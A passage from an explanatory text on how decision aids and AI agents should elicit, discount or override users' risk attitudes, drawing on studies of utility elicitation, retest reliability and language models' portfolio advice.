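A default of 60 percent does fairly well here because utility changes little near the best amount. The default costs the cautious client $300 a year and the bold one $150. Clients in the Canadian study paid fees of nearly 2.7 percent a year, about 1.7 points more than they would have paid for a lifecycle fund, which moves from stocks to bonds as the investor ages. On $100,000, the extra fee is $1,700 a year. A cheap default would therefore leave all three clients better off than an expensive adviser who understood their risk attitudes perfectly but did nothing else for them.

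That comparison favors a default over costly advice, but a few questions on a screen cost much less than an adviser. A client who would otherwise lose $300 a year should be willing to spend ten minutes answering them. The argument for defaults is also much weaker when the default is far from what the user wants, as the $1,200 loss in the table shows.

### Declared risk tolerance and other facts about the client

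In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked more than 400 independent German advisers and 450 members of the public to each recommend what share five fictional investors should hold in risky assets, with no fees involved. The investors were described by up to 14 randomly varied characteristics. Both groups considered the investor's declared risk tolerance, age, income and debts, mostly in the direction that portfolio theory recommends. Advisers responded more than the public to risk tolerance and much more to age.

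The table gives the median risky share that professionals would recommend to three types of investor, as predicted by the researchers' statistical model.

| Investor | Low declared risk tolerance | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young low earner | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| High earner aged 50 to 65 | 30% | 43% | 55% |
| Wealthy retiree | 11% | 24% | 36% |

Going from low to high risk tolerance adds about 25 points in every row. But a retiree who reports a high tolerance still gets a slightly safer portfolio than a young person who reports a low one.

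The choice of adviser matters about as much as the client's answer. For the young low earner with medium risk tolerance, the middle half of professional recommendations ranged from 39 to 65 percent. Some of this spread comes from the advisers' own preferences, since those with riskier portfolios recommended more risk, even though they earned nothing from doing so.

Language models that recommend portfolios can rely too much on one of the client's answers. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models recommend portfolios for 1,000 synthetic clients, choosing from 20 investment products. The clients' traits varied almost independently, so a high income, for example, was no more common among older clients. For each language model, Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the recommendations from the traits, and calculated how much each trait contributed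 to the predictions. The table shows the share contributed by the client's declared risk tolerance.

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Risk tolerance was the most important trait in every case, though the newer models relied on it less than GPT-4o did. Income had very little influence. GPT-5.4 based its cash recommendations more on the client's liquid assets. Web search made the portfolios more diversified, but for the three newer models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

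A high share may be correct. Foerster and colleagues note that in the simplest portfolio theory, differences in risk aversion account for all the variation in how much people should hold in stocks. An adviser that applied this theory perfectly would score close to 100 percent on Ross and Lo's measure. Ross and Lo object that a client's declared tolerance covers only willingness to take risks. The legal standard for suitable advice also requires an adviser to consider the client's capacity for risk, which depends on income, savings and when the client needs the money.

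*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) is more favorable to the models. It found that following GPT-5.2's advice would lead people to hold fewer stocks as they aged and to keep larger savings buffers, as theory recommends. But it also found that the model recommended different stock shares to men and women. Two thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts. The other third remained when the prompts differed only in stated gender, so the model was applying a profile based on gender.

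King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine language models. Each recommended one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the AI configurations put clients into similar, cautious portfolios and responded less than the advisers did to differences in the clients' circumstances. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one GPT-5.2 configuration closely matched the overall range of the advisers' recommendations.

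*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier draft of that study, describes the comparison in more detail. The advisers and models were given each client's age, wealth, income, experience and way of life, and had to infer the client's attitude to investing. That may explain why models treated clients so similarly in this study, when they followed a declared risk tolerance so closely in Ross and Lo's test. Models may rely heavily on a stated risk attitude and use a cautious default when none is given.

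The King's College researchers estimated that the most cautious configuration would turn £100,000 into about £189,100 after 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation before fees. That is 18 percent less money, but not necessarily less utility, because some clients would give up that much for lower volatility. The researchers reply that the cautious portfolios were hardly any less volatile over the long term. In the draft, moving one portfolio down the scale reduced returns by about one percentage point a year and ten-year volatility by only about a third of a point. If those market assumptions are right, even a fairly risk-averse client with 20 years to wait should choose the riskier portfolio.

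### Ignoring risk attitude and relying on it alone

An adviser who gives every client the adviser's own portfolio ignores the client's risk attitude. A model that turns the word "aggressive" into a portfolio of stocks makes the opposite mistake. Both mistakes can produce recommendations that look sensible, and a single conversation doesn't reveal them.

Applying the user's risk attitude to complete outcomes is a better remedy for the second mistake than giving that attitude less weight. Suppose two clients have the same utility function for total wealth, and both call themselves aggressive. Each has $100,000 to invest, but the first has another $900,000 in safe savings and the second has nothing else. If both put the full $100,000 into stocks and stocks halve in value, the first loses 5 percent of total wealth and the second loses 50 percent. Using the same utility function, the aid can recommend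 stocks to the first client and mostly bonds to the second. A label such as "aggressive" can't distinguish between them because it leaves out how the gamble would affect the rest of the client's life.

A builder can test an aid for both mistakes by changing one input at a time. Changing only the user's risk attitude should change the advice whenever the stakes are large and the options are close, and so should changing only the savings or the deadline. Comparing average recommendations can't replace this test, because an aid can match human advisers on average and still give most clients the wrong portfolio.

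### Measuring the loss across all users

To settle the dispute for a particular aid, researchers would have to sample its users at random, elicit their utility functions and calculate how much each one loses under the default. They could then see how much of the loss a better default could remove and how much only elicitation could. Suppose the three types of investor in the table of yearly losses are equally common, and a firm gives them all a portfolio with 80 percent in stocks. The average loss is $467 a year. Moving everyone to 60 percent, which is close to the best single default, reduces it to $150. Elicitation can recover at most that $150, and profiles might recover part of it with less effort.

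Reporting only the $467 would make elicitation look three times as valuable as it is. A fair test would therefore compare elicitation with the best default and the best set of profiles, then subtract the cost of the users' time. It should also report the largest losses as well as the average, because a builder may reasonably care more about a few patients who each lose months of healthy life than about many who each lose a day.

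Researchers would also need evidence of the benefit that is independent of the elicited utility functions. The truck comparison lacked this evidence. They should question some users twice, since random errors in the answers would make even identical users appear to need different options.

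## Whether people's answers about risk can be trusted

An elicited utility function is only as accurate as the answers used to build it. Some errors are biases, which push most people's answers in the same direction because of how the builder asks the question. Others are random, so the same person may answer differently next month even if nothing in their life has changed. Asking a question twice reveals random errors but not biases, because a biased question has the same effect both times.

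### Equivalent questions with different answers

A question that compares a sure outcome with a gamble involves four quantities: the sure outcome, the gamble's better and worse outcomes, and the probability of the better one. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, point out that the analyst can fix any three of these and ask for the fourth. People give the sure outcome in certainty-equivalent questions and the probability in probability-equivalent questions. In theory, both kinds of question give the same utility function.

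Hershey and colleagues reexamined 28 published utility curves for changes in wealth or returns on investment. Other researchers had divided each curve at a target and classified the two parts. Of the 17 curves from certainty-equivalent questions, 16 were risk-seeking below the target. Of the 11 from probability-equivalent questions, 9 were risk-averse there. Different people answered in each study, so these counts alone don't prove that the questions caused the difference. The version published the next year, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, adds experiments in which certainty-equivalent questions generally produced more risk-seeking answers.

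The analyst makes four other choices that should not matter but do: the size of the probabilities and amounts; whether the gamble involves gains, losses or both; whether the user takes on a risk or gets rid of one; and how the question describes the situation. McNeil and colleagues showed the effect of the last by comparing two descriptions of surgery.

The starting point of an interview can also affect people's answers. *Bias in Utility Assessments* reports that giving people an explicit anchor, or starting figure, could change both the size and the direction of the bias. MAUD worked downward from a 90 percent chance, so a program that worked upward from 10 percent might have given Frances different weights for her cola advertisements.

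The scaling constants people give can also be biased. Range insensitivity means that people adjust an attribute's weight too little when its range changes. After the pharmacy in the earlier example stopped stocking expensive drugs, a patient might have lowered the weight on cost only slightly, so the aid would have put too much weight on saving money. A splitting effect occurs when dividing an attribute into parts increases its total weight. If a builder replaces "appearance" with "color", "shape" and "finish", users tend to give the three parts more total weight than they gave appearance.

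### Distorted probabilities and fear of loss

Prospect theory, a description of how people actually choose between gambles, offers an explanation for much of the gap between the two kinds of question. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed uses the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

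They found a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With the figure for gains, a 10 percent chance counts as 19 percent, a 50 percent chance as 42 percent and a 90 percent chance as 71 percent. People also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, explain how people's reference point depends on the question. When the sure outcome is fixed and the probability varies (a probability-equivalent question), people tend to treat the sure outcome as something they already have. The gamble's worse outcome then feels like a loss, so they insist on a high probability of the better one. When the sure outcome varies (a certainty-equivalent question), people seem to start from the worst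 outcome and see everything else as a gain. Loss aversion therefore raises the utilities from probability-equivalent questions but not those from certainty-equivalent ones.

### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) describes a way to make the distortion of probabilities cancel out. In one of its experiments, people imagined choosing between two foreign investments whose payoffs depended on which of two candidates won an election. For one group, 13 finance researchers, the payoffs were in thousands of German marks.

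| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Common investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | Y |

Each person named the value of Y that made the two investments equally good. These values averaged 215. Each person's own answer then replaced the 100 in the question, and the new values of Y averaged 345.

Suppose one person gave these two average answers. Let w be the weight this person puts on a win for candidate 2, which may be quite different from the real probability. The answers imply

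w × [U(215) − U(100)] = (1 − w) × [U(80) − U(10)]

w × [U(345) − U(215)] = (1 − w) × [U(80) − U(10)].

The right sides are identical, so the left sides must be equal, and w cancels:

U(345) − U(215) = U(215) − U(100).

Going from 100 to 215 is therefore worth as much to this person as going from 215 to 345. Two more questions gave 503 and 709. If 100 has a utility of 0 and 709 a utility of 1, then 215, 345 and 503 have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The steps get longer (115, 130, 158 and 206), so each extra mark is worth less than the one before. The analyst doesn't have to know w, and Wakker and Deneffe didn't tell participants how likely each candidate was to win. The method requires only that w stay the same from one question to the next.

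Wakker and Deneffe also asked about years of life after an operation, starting from six years, and compared the results of three kinds of question. The table gives average answers from 41 people, though only 20 answered the probability-equivalent questions.

| Utility from trade-off questions | Years with that utility | Years with that utility, from certainty equivalents | Utility of the years in the second column, from probability equivalents |
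|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.88 |

An aid that relied on probability-equivalent answers would treat Wakker and Deneffe's participants as far more cautious than one that relied on trade-off answers. The trade-off questions gave similarly curved utility functions for money and for years of life. The other two kinds of question made people look more risk-averse about life than about money. Wakker and Deneffe attribute this to larger departures from expected utility. But participants always answered the trade-off questions first and the probability-equivalent questions last, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the difference.

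The method takes a few more questions, and in each one the person compares two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure outcome. Every answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects the rest of the curve. Wakker and Deneffe excluded 13 of the 54 participants in the life experiment, mostly for incomplete or inconsistent answers, although the participants were students and medical residents who knew about probabilities. The method also needs an attribute that can vary smoothly, so a builder could use it for a bumper's cost but not for its appearance.

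### Correcting the answers afterward

A builder can also keep the usual questions and correct the answers, as Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, propose for cases in which an analyst can't go over inconsistencies with the user. Take a probability-equivalent answer p, and give the gamble's outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. Under prospect theory, the user is indifferent when the weighted gain from the sure outcome equals the weighted loss:

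w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p) × U,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and U is the utility of the sure outcome. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p)].

For a certainty-equivalent answer with the worst outcome as the reference point, the corrected utility is simply w⁺(p).

These formulas make a large difference to the two bumper buyers.

| Question | Utility without correction | Utility with correction |
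|---|---|---|
| Sure cost as good as a coin flip between $40 and $100 ($83 or $70) | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Covered bumper's appearance | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Paying $40 for the worst look (k for cost) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Paying $100 for the best look (k for appearance) | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The scaling constants now sum to 0.64 instead of 1.1, so K changes from −1/3 to about 3.5. The correction turns cost and appearance from substitutes into complements for these buyers. For the risk-averse buyer, the covered bumper's expected utility is now 0.291 and the plain one's is 0.278, so the recommendation changes to the covered bumper. The risk-neutral buyer should still choose the covered bumper.

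Comparing sure outcomes can help test the correction, because distorted probabilities can't affect the buyer's answer. The builder could ask the risk-averse buyer what price for a plain-looking bumper is as good as paying $100 for one with the best finish. The original utility function predicts $62, and the corrected one about $57.

In an experiment by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, the correction removed the gap between the two kinds of question. But it applies typical figures for probability weighting and loss aversion to every user, so it is itself a default. Nine of the 41 people in the life experiment gave certainty equivalents equal to the gamble's average, and the correction could introduce errors into answers that had none. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* examines whether the evidence for the theory behind the correction is as strong as its supporters claim.

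Bleichrodt and colleagues' 2005 study suggests a simpler remedy, which is to have people compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure outcome. Sixty-five economics students attended five sessions, each using a different method to measure the utility of health states. Prospect theory described their answers better than expected utility when they compared a sure outcome with a gamble, but not when both options were gambles. The gambles used probabilities around 35 percent or lower, and the students overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do, so the result may not hold for other odds. Still, it supports the approach in the satellite interview, which kept both options uncertain.

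### How stable risk attitudes are

Retest reliability is the correlation between the answers the same people give to the same question on two occasions. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a guideline that a good measure should reach 0.8 over a week or two.

Measures of risk attitude are usually not very reliable. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. Reliability here means the estimated share of the differences between people that is not random error. It averaged 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks and 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things. It averaged only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between gambles, with averages of 0.33 for investment tasks and 0.21 for insurance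 tasks.

Multiattribute utility theory needs choices between gambles to work out a utility curve, but those choices are less repeatable than users' ratings of themselves. The builder can't work out the utility of a $70 bumper from a user's self-rating of 7 out of 10.

Individual choices can contain large errors even when group results are steady. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), 142 people chose one lottery from each of 91 pairs, then did so again on a second occasion. The share of people choosing each lottery hardly changed, but in 48 of the pairs, more than 30 percent of people switched. Random errors don't always cancel out across a group. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) points out that in most risk tasks, someone who chooses at random looks risk-seeking. An aid that used such a person's answers without correcting for these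 errors would recommend too much risk.

Different measures also disagree about the same person. The Basel–Berlin study gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a day of questionnaires and tasks. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, compared six of the tasks and found that people who took more risks than others in one often did not in another. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, looked at 39 measures and found an average correlation of 0.06 between self-ratings and tasks. Random error alone can't explain a figure that low, because two measures of one trait with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 should correlate at about √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39. Part of the remaining gap is probably because the self-ratings covered health and recreation as well as money.

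Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their preferences as they answer, using different mental strategies for different tasks. On this view, the user has no exact certainty equivalent before being asked, so the builder's choice of question helps determine the risk attitude that the aid attributes to the user.

More encouragingly, Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor from the measures, similar to the general factor in intelligence tests. Among 109 people they retested after six months, this factor had a retest reliability of 0.85, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*. People therefore seem to have a fairly stable general tendency toward or away from risk, which any single question measures badly. But the factor came mainly from self-ratings and predicts little about a given choice between gambles.

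Judgments about multiattribute outcomes may be more stable than choices between gambles. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* describes an experiment on air pollution policies that differed in consumer cost, illness and deaths. People's direct assessments of the outcomes were quite reliable over two weeks. If this holds more widely, the builder of a decision aid can trust the user's trade-offs more than the user's risk attitude.

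### One changed answer, seven language models

Unreliable answers matter only if they change the advice. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how much such answers change the share of savings that language models recommend holding in stocks.

The US Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, people chose one of four statements about financial risk, ranging from "Not willing to take any financial risks" to taking substantial risks for substantial returns. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, 41 percent chose a different statement the second time, and the retest reliability was 0.47. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, but the average answer hardly changed, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4.

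Bakshi and colleagues wrote profiles of 800 of these households, with each person's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. They gave each profile to seven language models twice, once with the 2007 risk answer and once with the 2009 answer, and changed nothing else. The table shows the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt repeated |
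|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The last column shows that randomness in the models is not the main cause. Rewording the prompt made little difference, even when it included an instruction to act in the client's best interest. The crisis doesn't explain the result either, because the recommendations also moved by 11 to 18 points for 171 people from the Basel–Berlin study, who rated their willingness to take financial risks twice within six months.

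Advice changed by an average of 20.4 points for clients under 40, but only 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. More of the younger clients had changed their answers, and those changes also affected their advice more, because the models limited older clients' stock share regardless of their answers. Advice also changed more for less wealthy households, but most of that difference disappeared once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for age.

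### How far to discount an answer

Some change in people's answers about risk is legitimate, because it may reflect a change in attitude. Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, the standard statistical theory of measurement error, to estimate how much of the change does.

Treat each answer as the person's true attitude plus a random error, and set the total variation in answers at 1. With a reliability of 0.47, true differences in attitude account for 0.47 of this variation and errors for 0.53. Age, income and the other facts in the profile predict 0.21. An adviser who already knows those facts learns something new only from the part of the answer they don't predict, which has a variation of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. Of that part, 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 is true attitude. The adviser should therefore move the estimate by the fraction

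(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

of the difference between the answer and the prediction. If the facts predict an answer of 2 and the client says 3, the best estimate is 2.33.

Bakshi and colleagues conclude that the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this discount would justify. The conclusion holds only under five assumptions:

- The error is independent of the true attitude.
- The error is also independent of the facts in the profile.
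- The model's advice changes in proportion to the answer and the facts.
- The retest correlation measures the answer's reliability, so people's true attitudes didn't change between interviews.
- A model that has been told the answer is very reliable responds to it as it would to the true attitude.

The assumption that attitudes stayed the same is doubtful. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) describes daily questions to 2,266 people in 2020. Their risk aversion changed from day to day along with the number of people in hospital with COVID-19. If some changes between 2007 and 2009 were real, the true reliability was higher and the discount should be smaller. With a reliability of 0.8, the fraction rises from 0.33 to 0.75. Six of the models would still have overreacted, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have reacted by about the right amount.

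To test the last assumption, the researchers told the models that almost everyone gives the same answer again years later. Without this note, five models responded to the risk answer about as strongly as with it, and the two Claude models responded 89 and 77 percent as strongly. This suggests that the models normally treat the answer as nearly exact, though a model might have ignored the note.

### A warning and a clarifying question

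Bakshi and colleagues first tried adding a truthful warning to the prompt that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. This reduced the average change in advice by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the seven models. But the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4 to 22 percent for clients who had refused all financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 points for the boldest clients. The models relied more on age and moved everyone toward a middling portfolio, rather than moving each client toward what all the facts predicted. Whether a cautious client's answer is accurate is a separate question from whether an aid may override the client in this way.

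The researchers also added each client's answers to three questions about particular investments, such as how likely the client was to put 10 percent of their income into a growth fund. The advice became more cautious and changed less, but the differences between clients shrank about as much. For six models, the researchers found no clear improvement in stability relative to those differences.

The best remedy was to ask the client whether a changed answer was intended. The researchers gave 200 of the profiles a previous answer and a current one that differed by one level. When asked, the client said in one version that the new answer was a mistake, and in the other that the change was deliberate. The table shows averages for the seven models, in percentage points.

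| How the model advised | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Change in advice after a deliberate one |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| With the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After one clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning damped both kinds of change equally because the model could not distinguish them. Asking the question did distinguish them, but this is a best case because the researchers wrote both the question and the clients' clear replies. A real client may not know why the answer changed, or may defend a careless answer to seem consistent.

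### When to ask more, discount or use a default

The same measurement theory shows when an unreliable answer is better than none. Suppose the loss from bad advice grows with the square of the error, as it roughly does when an investor holds too much or too little in stocks. If the builder ignores the answers and uses the average attitude for everyone, the average squared error equals the variance of true attitudes, which was 0.47 in the survey. If the builder uses each answer unadjusted, the average squared error equals the variance of the errors in the answers, 0.53. If the builder moves only 47 percent of the way from the average to each answer, the average squared error falls to 0.47 × 0.53, or about 0.25. The table repeats this calculation for other reliabilities, with the loss from the best single default set at 100.

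| Source of the user's risk attitude | Reliability | Loss if taken at face value | Loss if discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gamble task | 0.25 | 300 | 75 |
| One survey question, two years apart | 0.47 | 113 | 53 |
| Typical self-rating | 0.61 | 64 | 39 |
| Average of three questions like the survey's | 0.73 | 37 | 27 |
| General factor from 39 measures | 0.85 | 18 | 15 |

An answer with a reliability below 0.5 does more harm than good if the aid takes it literally. This is a strong argument for using defaults instead of asking a few gamble questions and treating the results as exact. Group averages also vary far less than individual choices, so a default based on many people's answers won't change much from one survey to the next. A default adjusted to the household's profile does better still. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, facts about a household predict enough of its risk attitude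 to reduce the default's loss to about 55, almost as low as the loss with the discounted answer alone.

Discounting makes a weak answer useful without taking more of the user's time. Using the facts and the discounted answer together would reduce the loss to about 37. Bakshi and colleagues recommend making the adjustment in the aid's own calculations, where a builder can check it, because the models applied their warning so unevenly. However, discounting shifts the estimates for atypical users the most, since their true attitudes are furthest from the prediction. It also doesn't correct bias. If a probability-equivalent question makes everyone look too cautious, the average answer is too cautious, and moving individual estimates toward that average leaves the error in place.

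Better questions can deal with both problems, at a cost in time. The figure of 0.73 in the table comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of n equally good questions about the same attitude:

n × 0.47 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.47).

For three questions, this is 1.41 / 1.94 = 0.73. The errors in the answers must be independent, so asking the same question again a minute later doesn't count. Nobody has tested whether three such questions would steady the language models' advice by this much. The general factor's 0.85 required a day of testing, which few users would accept.

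Reducing bias requires different kinds of question, not more of the same kind. *Risk-taker or risk-averse?*, a 2014 World Economic Forum article, advises researchers to use at least two procedures and to choose one that closely resembles the decision. For a bumper buyer, that could mean asking about uncertain bumper prices instead of cash lotteries. Even then, repeatable answers may measure the wrong thing. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* covers 220 studies of a popular computer test of risk-taking. It reports a retest reliability of 0.54, but the test barely distinguishes groups who should differ in how much risk they take.

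If users construct their preferences as they answer, the user should settle any contradiction between two answers, because averaging them would hide it. Wakker and Deneffe intend their method for this kind of interview, in which the analyst resolves inconsistencies with the user. A builder can keep the interview short by raising only the contradictions that affect the advice. For example, the risk-averse bumper buyer gave a certainty equivalent of $83, and the recommendation changes at $74. The builder could ignore the difference if a second kind of question implied $80, but if it implied $70, the builder should show the buyer both answers and the bumper that would be recommended under each.

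## When a decision aid should not follow the user's risk attitude

Even if a builder could measure a user's risk attitude perfectly, the aid might do better to act on a different one. The user may be willing to take risks that fall on other people, may be unable to bear the losses, or may make inconsistent choices. But a builder who overrides the user's attitude is again deciding how much risk the user should take.

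### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

The problem is most pressing for AI agents, which act for a user with little supervision, because the user may learn of a risk only after the agent has taken it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to build such an agent. A proxy represents the user and copies the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good results, and its builder sets or limits its risk attitude, perhaps offering a few versions. Other designs fall in between, such as a proxy that copies the user only within limits, or a default that the user can partly adjust.

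The case for proxies, which act on the user's own risk attitude, depends partly on why risk attitudes matter to people. Suppose an adviser secretly puts a cautious client's retirement savings into one very risky investment, and it pays off. If the client was cautious only to make sure they had enough money, the adviser has not harmed them. If they also cared about not having their savings put at risk, they have lost something they value, even though they are richer. Proxies may also earn more trust, since a cautious person is unlikely to trust an agent that gambles. People who know themselves well can predict what their proxy will do and accept responsibility for it.

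One argument for keeping a tool's built-in risk assumptions is that some users are reckless. A self-driving car should not copy a driver who likes to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, because other people share the danger. Copying a cautious user can also go wrong. If a passenger is very averse to being late, the car might speed to maximize the chance of arriving on time.

Builders can also be liable for what their agents do. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honor a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised. A builder might reduce its legal liability by making agents that closely copy their users, but Clatterbuck and colleagues think the builder would still be morally responsible for helping people take reckless risks more effectively.

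On balance, they see considerable advantages in off-the-shelf tools. OpenAI, which builds AI agents, funded their work, and builders have an interest in keeping control of their products. The argument about harm to other people is sound whoever funded it, but it doesn't justify limits on risks that only the user bears.

### Ranking the evidence about a risk attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubt that builders can make accurate proxies by asking people to choose between imaginary lotteries. They consider actual behavior more valid evidence than hypothetical choices, partly because people in one experiment avoided risk more when the payoffs were real. They also consider people's general descriptions of themselves more reliable than their lottery choices, and the retest figures in the previous section support that ranking.

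One proposal is to ask users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then assign each user to one of five classes. A travel agent program might get the most cautious class to the airport six hours before an international flight, the middle class three hours before and the boldest class one hour before. The program could then adjust to the user's behavior, but only for travel, because people's risk attitudes in different areas of life are only moderately correlated (about 0.5).

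This ranking counts against multiattribute utility theory, which relies on hypothetical gambles. But behavior also reflects habits, mistakes and the options a person had, and a patient facing a first operation has no past behavior to observe. The five classes are profiles, so they can misclassify atypical users, and they don't show how much of one attribute a user would give up for another. A builder could instead use the self-rating as a starting estimate and ask about gambles only when the answer could change the recommendation.

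### Deciding for one person or for thousands

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a patient with two possible treatments. The safe treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The risky one has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it, an average loss of 1.8 years. Even a patient who values every year equally might reasonably choose the safe treatment.

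Philosophers disagree about whether someone choosing for a patient should follow the patient's own risk attitude. Lara Buchak thinks we must defer to that attitude if we know it. If we don't, she recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Luc Bovens thinks we may reasonably choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's rule treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than denying them a chance of a gain, which is itself a risk-averse judgment. The earlier example of the fund investor gives a different reason for caution, since a default that was too bold cost far more than one that was too cautious.

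Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, also from 2022, adds the question of whom an AI agent stands in for. A patient makes the choice above once, but a builder may be making it for 10,000 patients. If all the patients get the safe treatment, they lose 20,000 years in total. If they all get the risky one, they lose about 18,000, and almost certainly fewer than 20,000. Thoma argues that someone who controls many such choices should be risk-neutral in each one.

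The total leaves out how the losses are distributed. About 1,000 patients would lose 18 years each and would not benefit from the other patients' good luck. The argument is much stronger when the gains and losses go to the same person. Many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Over 100 such tosses, the average gain is $12,500, and the chance of losing money overall is about 7 percent. An aid that makes many small, unrelated decisions for one user can therefore be nearly risk-neutral in each and still respect the user's attitude to risk in the total.

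Users may also have good reason to use a tool whose risk attitude differs from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that delegating every possible decision requires nearly identical values, but delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense if the agent is better informed. Suppose the fund investor, whose risk tolerance is $20,000, wrongly believes that the fund beats savings by 3 cents per dollar instead of 6. Investing alone, they would put in $15,000, which is worth $675 to them. A tool with the right figure and a fixed risk tolerance of $16,000 would invest $24,000, which is worth $864 to them.

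### How language models choose for other people

Clatterbuck and others later tested how language models choose on someone else's behalf. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices between a sure amount and an even-odds gamble with an average payoff of ten tokens. The models chose for themselves, for another AI or for a human whose preferences they had to estimate. The sure amounts went up in steps, so a risk-neutral model would have a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5 tokens.

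Five of the nine models were more cautious when a human would benefit than when they would benefit themselves. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 for itself to 7.76 for a human, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed close to risk-neutral whoever would benefit. The models knew nothing about the particular human, so they were applying a default about people in general.

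When the payoffs were in dollars, Claude Sonnet 5 was also more cautious with larger gambles. It gave up about 10 percent of the average payoff for certainty in a $10 gamble and 24 percent in a $10 million one. A user who tested it only with small sums would underestimate its caution with large ones.

### Willingness and capacity

Users are the authority on their own willingness to take risk, because it is an attitude. But their capacity to bear loss depends on facts about their finances, and Ross and Lo noted that advisers must by law consider it too.

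Suppose a parent has $80,000 invested and must pay $60,000 in tuition over the next two years. The parent can lose at most $20,000, or 25 percent, and still pay. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce Charles Schwab figures for three model portfolios, covering 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Yearly return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 32.3% |
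| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 44.4% |

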